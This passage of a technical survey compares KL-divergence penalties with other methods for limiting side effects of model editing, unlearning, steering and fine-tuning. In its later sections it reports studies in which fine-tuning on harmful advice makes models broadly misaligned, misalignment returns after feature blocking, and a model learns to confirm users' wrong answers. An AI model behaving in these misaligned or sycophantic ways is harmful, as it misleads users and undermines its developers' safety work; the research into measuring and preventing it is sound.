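Every version predicted at least 99.6% of the new answers' tokens on the edited prompts, so failed edits don't explain the differences. The prefix term alone restored nearly all of the lost general ability but brought locality only to 9.15. The target-excluded term alone, which applies at the position where the edit acts, restored both general ability and locality to nearly the level of the full method, so on this dataset that is the position to preserve.

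The full KL conflicts with the edit in principle, but the edits succeeded here because the hinge has a stronger effect below its 85% threshold. When the log-odds of "Paris" rise by one unit, the hinge falls by 1, while the full KL rises by the difference between the new and old probabilities of "Paris". Below the threshold, that difference is at most 0.84, or about 0.5 after multiplying by the KL weight of 0.6, so the combined loss still falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. Above the threshold, the hinge no longer applies, and the full KL pushes the probability back down until the hinge applies again. This back-and-forth may explain the lost locality, since all 3,000 edits share one matrix, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

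The choice of main loss mattered even more than the exclusion of the answer. The next table gives locality without the prefix term.

| Main loss | Full KL at target positions | Target-excluded KL |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.55 | 26.77 |
| Hinge | 32.90 | 41.30 |

Cross-entropy probably interferes with the penalty more than the hinge does because its gradient never reaches zero, even though that gradient is weaker near the threshold. Jeong and colleagues closed part of the locality gap by adding a threshold to cross-entropy. With penalty weights adjusted until the paraphrase score was similar (46.2), locality was 37.5, against 44.75 for KLOD. Their thresholded loss stops only when the average loss over the answer's tokens is low enough, whereas the hinge stops for each token separately. This difference can have little effect on CounterFact results, because only 1.3% of CounterFact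 answers have more than one token.

### A different pattern on ZsRE

The two preservation terms contributed more equally on ZsRE, a set of factual questions with new answers. Locality was 86.5 with both terms, 81.3 without the prefix term, 82.1 without the target-excluded term and 50.9 with neither. Either term alone recovered most of the lost locality, and adding the other gained four or five more points. Plain cross-entropy scored 51.2, so the hinge alone again did not improve locality.

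Jeong and colleagues tested whether the datasets differ because the new answer's probability before the edit is typically much lower in CounterFact. They sorted the edits into quarters by that probability and measured how much adding *L*_nt to the hinge improved locality. On CounterFact, the gain was 45.7 points in the quarter with the least likely answers and 33.3 in the quarter with the most likely. On ZsRE it hardly varied. The term therefore helps more when the new answer is unlikely, but it still adds 33 points for the most likely answers, so most of the contrast between the datasets has some other cause.

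The unrelated predictions also changed in different ways on the two datasets. With the hinge alone, 98% of CounterFact's locality predictions changed, and about 19% of all its locality predictions switched to a token from the new answer of the edit paired with that prompt. An example would be predicting "Paris" after "Pike Place Market is in downtown", a prompt paired with the Space Needle edit. On ZsRE, 49% of locality predictions changed, but only 0.1% switched in this way. The CounterFact figure may understate the leakage, because a prompt could also pick up an answer from one of the other 2,999 edits, which would be counted among the other changes.

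### The cost in generalisation

KLOD's edits carried over to paraphrases 47.4% of the time, against 55.8% for plain cross-entropy. Any penalty on the edit text is likely to reduce this somewhat, since an edit works on a paraphrase only if the change spreads beyond that text. But on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KLOD did better than cross-entropy on both paraphrases (68.1 against 55.2) and locality (29.5 against 8.1).

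The threshold controls a trade-off between paraphrase accuracy and locality. When it was raised from 85% to nearly 100%, the Llama model scored 62.4 on paraphrases and 19.5 on locality, beating plain cross-entropy on both. The lower paraphrase score in the main results is therefore largely due to the 85% setting. The scores above were computed with the correct earlier tokens of each answer supplied, but the trade-off also appeared when the model wrote freely. On 500 cases, its answers to paraphrases were exact matches 48.0% of the time at the 85% threshold and 61.6% at the higher one, compared with 53.0% for cross-entropy.

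Averaged over three training seeds, locality on CounterFact was 46.5 with KLOD and 1.9 with cross-entropy. After 150,000 ZsRE edits, KLOD's locality was still around 60, roughly twice that of cross-entropy. KLOD adds a modest amount of time, taking 0.37 seconds per CounterFact edit on Llama instead of 0.16. But with a locality of 45% after 3,000 edits, more than half of the unrelated predictions still changed.

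### Drift at each kind of position

Jeong and colleagues also measured the original-to-modified KL after the 3,000 CounterFact edits, in nats per token.

| Prompt | Positions | Cross-entropy | KLOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Prefix | 2.70 | 0.03 |
| Edited | Target, full vocabulary | 15.94 | 4.94 |
| Edited | Target, new answer excluded | 8.97 | 0.15 |
| Paraphrase | Prefix | 2.30 | 0.15 |
| Paraphrase | Target, full vocabulary | 10.12 | 1.76 |
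| Paraphrase | Target, new answer excluded | 8.12 | 0.58 |
| Unrelated | Prefix | 2.48 | 0.14 |
| Unrelated | Answer, full vocabulary | 10.14 | 1.13 |

KLOD trains directly on two of these quantities, the prefix KL and the target-excluded KL on edited prompts, so their low values are expected. The unrelated prompts are a stronger test, and there the divergence at the answer fell by a factor of nine. KLOD's target-excluded divergence was also low in the tail as well as on average. Across edited prompts and paraphrases, its 99th percentile was 3.1 nats, well below the median of 8.4 for cross-entropy.

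The table also shows that a full KL can be misleading at a target position. Of KLOD's 4.94 nats on edited prompts, about 4.8 come from the rise in the new answer's probability. If that answer was originally very unlikely, a divergence of 4.8 nats leaves all other tokens with a combined probability of about 0.8%. A typical new answer therefore ended near 99%, far past the threshold. The hinge doesn't lower an answer's probability once it passes the threshold, and updates for other edits may have raised it further.

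Prefix positions can mislead in the other direction. On Qwen, the editing method UltraEdit had a smaller divergence than KLOD at the prefix positions of unrelated prompts (0.19 against 0.26), but a larger one at the answers to those prompts (2.99 against 1.54), and its locality was lower (12.9 against 29.5). A developer who averaged the KL over whole prompts could pick the wrong method, because a prompt contains many more prefix positions than answer positions.

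The results of varying the weights are consistent with the ablations. Raising λ_nt from 0.2 to 0.8 increased CounterFact locality from 35.3 to 47.4 and lowered the paraphrase score from 48.2 to 45.1. Raising λ_prefix from 0.5 to 1.5 increased locality only from 44.3 to 45.0. Jeong and colleagues had picked both weights on 500 separate ZsRE questions, where locality stayed between 88.4 and 88.9 at every setting they tried. Their λ_nt of 0.6 was therefore not tuned for CounterFact, where a higher value might work better.

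### Why scoring the edit text can protect other prompts

A penalty computed only on the edit texts can also protect unrelated prompts, which seems odd at first. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found something similar in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained models on a new task, measured the original-to-modified KL on that task's prompts, and compared it with how much the models forgot older skills. A quadratic curve in the KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models.

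Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a more direct test on the image classifier, which had to classify digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different outputs were equally right. They worked out which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the original model's outputs and trained on those. The model forgot less than it did when trained on arbitrary correct labels or with reinforcement learning. KLOD applies much the same principle to a fact, favoring the way of making "Paris" likely that changes the fewest other predictions.

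A related method, from *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares the original and modified models' distributions over correct responses only. The paper points out that a KL penalty over all responses, in either order, limits how accurate a model can become when the original makes mistakes. If training raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 90%, the original-to-modified KL is at least 0.31 nats, even if the correct answers keep their relative frequencies. In that case, the divergence over correct responses alone is zero. The method requires a way to tell which responses are correct, so it can be used for mathematics problems but not for requests such as writing a poem.

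### Which distribution comes first

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence determines whether the penalty is more sensitive to lost behaviour or to new behaviour. If an intervention cuts the probability of an option from 2% to 0.1%, the original-to-modified KL is 0.041 nats and the modified-to-original KL is 0.016 nats. If the probability instead rises from 0.1% to 2%, the two values swap. The gap widens as an option disappears. When the 2% option falls to one in a million, the original-to-modified KL reaches 0.18 nats, while the modified-to-original KL can never exceed 0.0202 nats, however rare the option becomes.

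*Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses the original-to-modified order because the usual worry in fine-tuning is that a model will lose abilities it had. KLOD, KnowledgeEditor and the TOFU baseline use the same order. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, ROME and KL-then-steer put the modified model first.

Papers differ on which model comes first in "forward" and "reverse" KL. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL puts the modified model first. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses that order as its standard, so its "reverse-KL" puts the original model first.

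Suppose the original model refuses a harmless question with a probability of 0.01%, and a change makes refusal more likely. The table shows how the two orders behave as that change grows. Each slope is the increase in the penalty per unit increase in the log-odds of refusing.

| Probability of refusing | Original-to-modified KL | Slope | Modified-to-original KL | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.05 |
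| 70% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.02 |

While the refusal is emerging, the modified-to-original KL resists it several times as strongly as the original-to-modified KL does. Once the model refuses almost always, the modified-to-original KL is nearly flat, while the original-to-modified KL is at its steepest. In the unlearning runs with "I don't know" answers, an original-to-modified penalty failed to stop the model from refusing everything. A modified-to-original penalty might have counteracted the change earlier, and repeating those runs with the order reversed would be an easy way to test this.

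The flat region also explains a result about learning. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to match a teacher's distributions, using each order of the KL in turn and keeping all other settings fixed. On recent news that the model didn't know, accuracy was 38.0% with the teacher's probabilities as weights and 11.0% with the student's. The gap was smaller on tool use, which the model could already partly do, at 66.3% against 55.7%. When the student's probabilities are the weights, a right answer that the student considers very unlikely gets almost no weight. A preservation penalty weighted this way would have the same difficulty restoring a fact that an intervention had almost erased.

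Other experiments favour the opposite order for other purposes. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the modified-to-original penalty worked better, probably because the alternative kept the outputs more varied than mathematics requires. *Unilogit* (2025) also found that reverse KL forgot more at the same utility, but it tested this in the forget loss, where the aim is to take probability away. None of these comparisons changes only the order of a retain penalty in an edit or unlearning run, so the case for either order in that role rests on the arithmetic.

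The choice may not matter for strongly restrained interventions. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with penalties that in effect used opposite orders of the KL divergence. The two penalties gave almost the same accuracy for a given divergence, as the quadratic approximation predicts.

### Whose text to score

A next-token distribution depends on the preceding text, which can come from a dataset, the original model or the modified model. Suppose an intervention makes a model start 5% of its answers in pirate slang, which the original never used. On a fixed retain text in plain English, the penalty includes only a small loss of probability at the first word, about 0.05 nats, and doesn't measure what the model would write after a pirate opening. On text written by the modified model, about one response in twenty contains the slang, so the penalty can be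 measured there too.

Text from the modified model also has a gap, because it rarely includes contexts that the model has stopped producing. Fixed text can include contexts that neither the original nor the modified model would produce, such as the bad financial advice in Soligo and colleagues' retain set.

The choice of text is tied to the order of the distributions. Over whole responses *y*, the modified-to-original KL is a sum over positions:

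$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p_\phi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}))\big]$$

In the modified-to-original order, the earlier tokens *y*_{<t} come from the modified model, whereas in the original-to-modified order they come from the original. The original-to-modified order is much easier to train on because the intervention can't change the original model's texts, so a developer can generate them once and treat them as fixed.

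When the modified model writes the text, the gradient also includes each token's effect on later ones. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* derives it for a separate vector *u*ₜ at each position, added just before the final matrix *W* that produces the logits. The gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F_t(u_t)\,u_t\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{u_t}\log p_u(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \sum_{s>t}\log\frac{p_u(y_s \mid y_{<s})}{p_0(y_s \mid y_{<s})}\Big]$$

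The first part is the direct effect on the current prediction, which the training code can compute exactly at each position of a sampled text. The second part is the effect through later text. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "yes" or "no", and the rest of the answer will diverge by 3 nats after "yes" and 1 nat after "no". Raising the log-odds of "yes" then raises the expected later divergence at a rate of 0.5. A single sampled answer gives an estimate of 1.5 if it starts with "yes" and −0.5 if it starts with "no", so the estimate has the wrong sign half the time. In practice the later log ratios also vary from sample to sample, and an answer may have hundreds of them.

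Many training programs omit this second part. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that a token-level penalty counts only a token's own divergence against it, whereas the penalty on the whole response also counts the divergence of everything that follows. In the pirate example, a token-level penalty would not discourage the opening word for the slang that comes after it.

Tang and Munos describe a more serious error in code that estimates the KL from sampled tokens. A natural estimate is the log ratio log(*p*_φ/*p*₀) at the sampled token, which is correct on average. But differentiating this estimate gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without preserving the model's original behavior. For example, if "yes" has a probability of 0.7, the derivative with respect to its log-odds is 0.3 when the sample is "yes" and −0.7 when it is "no", so the average is 0.7 × 0.3 −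 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A popular refinement adds *p*₀/*p*_φ − 1 to the estimate. Differentiating that version does pull the model back, but it follows the gradient of the original-to-modified KL at each token, which is the reverse of the order in the formula.

Tang and Munos saw the difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The refined estimate did little to reduce the KL it was supposed to measure. A correct token-level gradient reduced it, and gradients that included the effect on later text reduced it faster. Neither problem arises when the penalty sums over the whole vocabulary on fixed retain text.

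### A substitute for the noisy gradient

MISVO, the method in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, drops the second part of the gradient and simplifies the first. It samples responses from the original model, averages the Fisher matrix at each position over them, and uses the penalty

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t u_t^T \bar F_t\, u_t$$

In this setting, *u*ᵀ*Fu* is the variance of the logit changes *Wu*, weighted by the original model's probabilities. For the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), raising the first logit by 1 gives a variance of 0.21 and a penalty of 0.105. Raising all three logits by 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the variance is zero.

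The second part of the gradient can be dropped for small vectors because it depends on the later divergence, which shrinks with the square of the vectors' length, while the first part shrinks only in proportion to the length. The paper proves bounds on both errors, but they grow quickly as the vectors get longer and are not very informative for large interventions.

MISVO fits new vectors for each prompt while the model is answering it, so it has no retain set of other prompts. It repeatedly samples several responses, scores them with a reward model and adjusts the vectors towards higher rewards, then returns the best response found. In the comparisons, every method generates the same number of responses per prompt, either 256 or 1,024. MISVO had the highest average reward in five of seven combinations of model and task. In a sixth, code written by Llama-3-8B, it tied with sampling that many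 responses and keeping the best.

A smaller experiment compared penalties on 100 prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B. It measured KL on text from the original model and summed it over each response.

| Method | Reward | Length of the vectors | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on the vectors' squared length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
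| Best of 256 samples, no steering | 8.89 | – | – |

The direct KL penalty did worse than its approximation on both reward and divergence. A noisy gradient would produce this result, though the paper doesn't identify the cause. MISVO's small lead in reward over unpenalised steering is much less certain than its drop in KL, since rewards varied by about 3 points between prompts. Even so, 47.5 nats over at most 512 tokens is at least 0.09 nats per token, so these weren't tiny changes.

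Another test on the same model compared sources of text for the Fisher matrix. Over 500 prompts, the reward was 9.26 with text and probabilities from the original model, 9.06 with text from the steered model and probabilities from the original, and 8.92 with both from the steered model. The direct KL penalty scored 8.35. These figures come from one random seed, but they give no reason to generate fresh text at every step. Without this step, MISVO already used 10.7 gigabytes of memory and 49 seconds per prompt on this model, compared with 3.7 gigabytes and 24 seconds for sampling alone.

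In a different setting, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets, mixing in 5% ordinary helpful conversations trained with cross-entropy. They compared helpful answers from an existing, mostly synthetic dataset with answers the original model gave to the same kind of prompts. Averaged over the four datasets, incoherent answers to general questions fell from 18.5% to 14.5% when the original model had written the helpful answers. Misaligned answers were about equally rare with either source, at 2.2% and 1.9%. Cross-entropy on the original model's text approximates a KL penalty, so one would expect the improvement in coherence, but each figure is from a single run.

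### Outputs or activations

A penalty on outputs can miss damage at positions where the original model gives one token nearly all the probability. Suppose the right token's logit is 9.2 above that of its only rival, so its probability is 99.99%. If an intervention reduces this margin to 5, the probability is still 99.3%. The original-to-modified KL is only 0.006 nats, although the margin has shrunk by almost half. On a harder question with an original margin of 3, the same 4.2-logit drop would lower the right token's probability from 95% to 23%. If the retain set contains only easy questions, a KL penalty will do little to prevent this change.

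A penalty on activations would be the same for both questions if their activations moved by the same amount. But like RMU's retain loss, it doesn't measure how much a change affects the output, so it may prevent a harmless change while allowing a smaller one that flips an answer.

Kaczér and colleagues compared the KL penalty directly with LDIFS, which penalises the squared distance between the original and modified activations at every fifth layer and every token position. They computed both penalties on the harmful training texts themselves. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over the four datasets.

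| Penalty | General questions | Questions like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL, weight 0.1 | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS, weight 1.0 | 18.8% | 36.0% |

LDIFS neither reduced the spread of misalignment nor hindered learning of the training task. The penalty was probably too light, so the result reflects its weight more than the choice to measure activations. In the comparison in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, the activation penalty was probably too heavy. It penalized the vectors' length, which is the size of the change in activations because the vectors enter at the last layer. It allowed almost no divergence and gave less reward than sampling without steering. A fair test would tune each penalty to the same success on the target and then compare the damage.

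The Fisher penalty in MISVO combines the two approaches by measuring the change in activations and weighting each direction by its effect on the next-token probabilities. This is easy to compute at the last layer, where a single matrix turns activations into logits. At an earlier layer, the calculation has to include every layer above it, and the result still describes only small changes.

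## Does a KL penalty do better than the alternatives?

A developer can also limit damage without measuring a KL divergence, by mixing retain examples into the training data, penalising distance in weights or activations, projecting the change away from directions the model uses on retain texts, or restricting where the intervention acts. None of these is consistently better or worse than a KL penalty. The penalty did best in tests where researchers computed it on separate retain texts, and had much greater drawbacks when they computed it on the training texts themselves.

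### Mixing in retain examples

Mixing, also called interleaving, means adding examples of good behaviour to the data and training on everything with cross-entropy. It needs no reference model during training. In the study of bad medical advice, a KL penalty kept the behaviour narrow but mixing did not. Kaczér and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each.

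The KL penalty was compared with several other defences. Preventive steering adds a vector for an "evil" persona to the activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction, and removes the vector afterwards. Inoculation prompting uses a system prompt that describes the model as an evil, malicious assistant during training, then restores the normal prompt. Interleaving adds ordinary helpful conversations to the training data at a rate of 5%.

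The latest version of the paper favours a refinement called Interleaving++, which chooses the conversations by how much they separate aligned from misaligned models. Each candidate answer gets the score

$$s = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

where the first loss is an average over several deliberately misaligned models and ε is a small constant. If the misaligned models have a loss of 1.5 on an answer and the aligned model has a loss of 1.0, the score is about 0.5. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so Interleaving++ filters them out. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the dataset under test.

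The table averages the results over the four datasets, with one training run for each.

| Defence | Misaligned general answers | Incoherent general answers | Misaligned answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random 5% | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
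| Interleaving++, 5% | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The last column measures whether the model still learned its narrow task, so higher is better. The KL penalty kept general answers the most coherent but lost almost half of the task performance, while Interleaving++ lost none.

The gap was similar on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but 5% of selected data no longer matched the KL penalty on general questions, leaving 4.5% of answers misaligned compared with 2.8% under the penalty. With 50% of selected data, that rate fell to 0.3%, and the model still gave misaligned answers in the training domain 41% of the time, compared with 19% under the KL penalty and 44% without a defence.

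These results provide little evidence about a KL penalty on a retain set, because the penalty here was computed on the harmful training answers. Using a single weight for all four datasets also increased the loss in task performance. On insecure code, a weight of 0.03 lowered misaligned answers to general questions from 4.0% to 0.5% and kept nearly all of the task performance (50.2%, compared with 51.6% without a penalty). On medical advice, the same weight kept all of the task performance but left 10.3% of answers to general questions misaligned.

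Another group compared seven methods and computed the KL penalty on separate examples of good behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and gave each method about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers. The KL penalty gave the best balance between learning the narrow task and staying aligned elsewhere, beating several more elaborate methods, including gradient projection and a penalty on internal representations. Mixing the 300 answers into the training data wasn't enough to stop the spread of misalignment. Giving them more weight eventually stopped it, but the model then learned less of the task. Every method, including the KL penalty, involved some trade-off between the two goals.

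The same researchers also trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some of the examples, a user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation; no user proposed a wrong one. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers. Using corrections of false claims about capital cities as retain data didn't reliably stop the model from agreeing with wrong divisors; only corrections of wrong divisors did. Results in this setting varied widely between runs, so they don't give a precise ranking of the methods.

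Data quality is a likely reason that mixing worked for Kaczér and colleagues but not in the seven-method comparison. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since Kaczér and colleagues used 270 examples (5% of 5,400) and the comparison used 300. Those 300 answers came from a preference dataset, in which the preferred answer was sometimes good only relative to a worse one. When the researchers replaced them with a more varied set of safety examples, mixing worked better.

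The studies also measured misalignment differently. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if a judge found it coherent and scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. The seven-method comparison used a threshold of 80, so a coherent answer that scored 50 counted as misaligned only there. Mixing may also hide misalignment from either test, since Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could reappear when a prompt resembled the harmful training data.

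Part of the difference between mixing in good examples and using a KL penalty comes from who wrote the examples. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, incoherent general answers fell from 7.4% to 1.8% when the original model had written the examples, close to the 0% with the KL penalty. Misaligned answers stayed at about 5% with either set of examples.

### What the penalty cost on harmless tasks

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models might apply a defence to every job, most of which are harmless. To test how much this would hinder the harmless jobs, Kaczér and colleagues made an arithmetic task with redefined operators. In tier 1, plus and times swap meanings, so 4 + 2 is 8. Tiers 2 and 3 redefine more of the operators.

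| Training | Tier 0 (ordinary arithmetic) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% |
| With a KL penalty | 48.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| With Interleaving++ | 37.1% | 36.1% | 32.5% | 38.5% |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing about the new meanings. This is surprising at a weight of 0.1, because under the formula in the section on retain sets, the new answer could still reach a probability of about 91% even if the retain prompt were identical to the target prompt. The code may scale the KL more heavily than the formula does, for instance by summing it over positions, or one pass through the data may have been too short. A lighter penalty might have let the model learn, but the researchers reported only one weight on this task.

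The KL penalty did not lower the score on questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model answered none correctly, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6%. The answers are extracts from the passages, so the original model probably gave them a much higher probability than "4 + 2 = 8". A task can be new to a model without contradicting its confident predictions, and the penalty hinders learning only when the task does contradict them.

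The third test used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 66.3% of school mathematics problems before training and 90.7% afterwards. A KL weight of 0.1 lowered the final score to 87.7%, a weight of 0.3 lowered it to 78.3%, and a weight of 1 lowered it to 61.3%, below the starting score. Preventive steering, at the strength that worked best against misalignment, lowered it to 38.3%. Interleaving and inoculation prompting did not lower it. These scores are averages over three runs, each tested on 100 problems.

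### Penalising distance in weights or features

A penalty on distance in weights treats every parameter alike, so a small change follows *g*, the direction that lowers the target loss fastest, regardless of the retain texts. In the earlier two-parameter example, a change along *g* did far more damage on the retain set than a KL-penalized change with the same gain, but only about half as much on prompts the retain set didn't cover. A penalty on distance in weights therefore protects prompts the developer can list poorly, but it may be useful for protecting prompts the developer forgot.

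The only direct comparison in model editing strongly favours KL. KnowledgeEditor preserved over 98% of the model's other predictions with a KL constraint, but less than half with a limit on how much the weights could change. However, the test used inputs from the same kinds of data as the retain inputs, where a KL constraint should do best.

Penalties on activations, also called feature penalties, use retain texts but not the model's outputs. Kaczér and colleagues tested one, LDIFS, at five weights from 0.01 to 1, and it had almost no effect at any of them.

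Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised a few chosen features much more heavily. They chose them using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary for layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 features. They first fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. They then took the 250 features whose activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most, and tested them by steering. A feature passed if steering along it made the original model misaligned and steering against it repaired the misaligned model. They kept 20 features.

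They then trained a fresh copy of the model with a one-sided penalty on those features. If a feature had risen with misalignment, the penalty applies only when its activation rises above its value in the original model. An increase from 0.5 to 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.3², or 0.09, and a decrease to 0.2 gives none. If a feature had fallen with misalignment, the penalty applies only when its activation falls below the original value. All other features can change without penalty.

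With a penalty weight of 13,000, the method removed an average of 93% of the emergent misalignment across six kinds of harmful training data. The models' success at their narrow tasks fell by 4% in relative terms, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The same 20 features worked in all six domains, although the researchers had found them using only financial advice. Penalising 20 random features did nothing, so the effect depended on which features were penalised.

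The researchers also tested a KL penalty in all six domains, with weights from 0 to 1. For a similar reduction in misalignment, it generally lowered task success more than the feature penalty did. They took this baseline from Kaczér and colleagues, who apply the KL penalty to the training texts. The feature penalty also uses those texts, but it penalizes only 20 features, whereas the KL penalty applies to every change in the output, including the changes the task requires. The result is good evidence for the feature penalty when a developer has no retain set, but it doesn't show whether the feature penalty beats a KL penalty on well-chosen retain texts.

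Misalignment also gradually returned under BLOCK-EM when training continued past the first pass through the data, even with heavy penalties. Changes in the layers above layer 20 can't fully explain this, because misalignment came back even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers. It disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activations during generation with those of the original model, so it still depended on layer-20 features that weren't on the list. A new search found some of these features, and blocking them as well kept misalignment lower.

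### Projecting the change away from retained directions

Blocking lists the directions that training may not use more strongly. Projection starts from the other side and lists the directions that retain texts use. Let the columns of *K* be the activations that reach a weight matrix *W* on those texts, and let *P* be the change to the matrix. The new output is

$$(W + P)K = WK + PK$$

If *PK* = 0, the layer's output on the retain activations doesn't change, however large *P* is. If *K* also includes every token position in the retain texts, the inputs to later layers stay the same, so the KL divergence on those texts is exactly zero. With this constraint, the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight.

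To find such a change, the developer computes the eigenvectors of *KK*ᵀ. If *u* has an eigenvalue of zero, then ‖*K*ᵀ*u*‖² = *u*ᵀ*KK*ᵀ*u* = 0, so no retain activation has any component along *u*. With these eigenvectors as the columns of *U*₀, the projector is

$$N = U_0U_0^T$$

and any proposed change *P̃* becomes safe for the retain texts once it is multiplied by *N* to give *P* = *P̃N*.

The space of directions that no retain activation uses is called the null space. AlphaEdit projects factual edits onto this space. The matrix *C* in ROME has a similar but softer effect, because it penalizes changes along common directions instead of forbidding them. AlphaEdit still needs its KL term to protect the edited subject itself.

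If *K* is incomplete, protecting the subjects in it can make the edit affect other subjects more. In the earlier example, the Space Needle had the key (1, 1) and another Seattle landmark had the key (1, 0.9). Suppose *K* contains only the second landmark. The smallest change that fully edits the Space Needle without affecting that landmark multiplies each key by (−9, 10), because −9 + 10 = 1 and −9 + 9 = 0. A third subject with the key (0, 1), which isn't in *K*, then receives ten times the Space Needle's change, compared with 80% of it under ROME's formula. Because the Space Needle's key is so close to the landmark's, the edit has to be large to change one and not the other, and it can then have a large effect on unprotected subjects.

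Real retain sets have a different problem. They usually contain far more tokens than an activation has entries, so no eigenvalue is exactly zero. Projection methods treat small eigenvalues as if they were zero. If the cut-off is γ, then

$$\|PK\|_F \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|P\|_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With γ = 0.01 and a change of norm 10, the retain outputs together can move by at most 1. The meaning of γ depends on the amount of data, because *KK*ᵀ is a sum over tokens. Including every retain text twice doubles all the eigenvalues and leaves fewer directions below the same cut-off.

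*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses this projection for unlearning. It inserts a small matrix after the MLP in several layers without changing the model's own weights. For each activation on a forget text, it finds a nearby activation that makes the original answer more likely. It then pushes the new matrix's output towards the negative of that activation, within the directions the projection allows. The best change has an exact formula, so this last step needs no iterative training.

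On Llama-2-7B with 5% of the TOFU authors removed, the projected change lowered overlap with the correct answers from 0.97 to 0.48 on the forget set and from 0.98 to 0.89 on the retain set. NPO scored 0.58 on the forget set and 0.65 on the retain set. A model never trained on the forgotten authors scored 0.40 and 0.98, so the projected change came fairly close to it on both.

Results were weaker on hazardous knowledge. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on biology fell from 64.5% to 37.0%, still well above chance, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 60.8% to 48.7%. RMU did worse in this comparison, with 40.9% on biology and 42.4% on MMLU, although it lost only 1.5 points on MMLU in the attention-smoothing experiments. The null-space study's MMLU test concentrates on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where damage is most likely, and this may explain much of the disagreement. If so, a projection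 built largely from general text protected these neighbouring subjects poorly.

In a separate test on Phi-1.5, moderately shrinking the general part of the retain set made little difference, but utility and the retain score began to fall when very few WikiText examples were left. Forgetting hardly changed, so a developer who watches only the forget score would not notice that *K* had become too small. Loosening the cut-off γ from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering utility from 0.520 to 0.504 without improving forgetting.

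The same algebra can make a steering vector depend on the prompt. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the constant vector with *P***h**, the product of a matrix and the current activation. On harmless prompts, *P***h** should be close to zero. On harmful ones, a least-squares fit makes it as close as possible to a vector that triggers refusals. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts each model resisted and its average score on four tests of usefulness.

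| Model | No steering | Constant refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0% / 67.1 | 100.0% / 29.1 | 91.9% / 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.6% / 77.6 | 100.0% / 19.7 | 97.3% / 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 24.7% / 63.8 | 99.4% / 2.4 | 98.2% / 62.4 |

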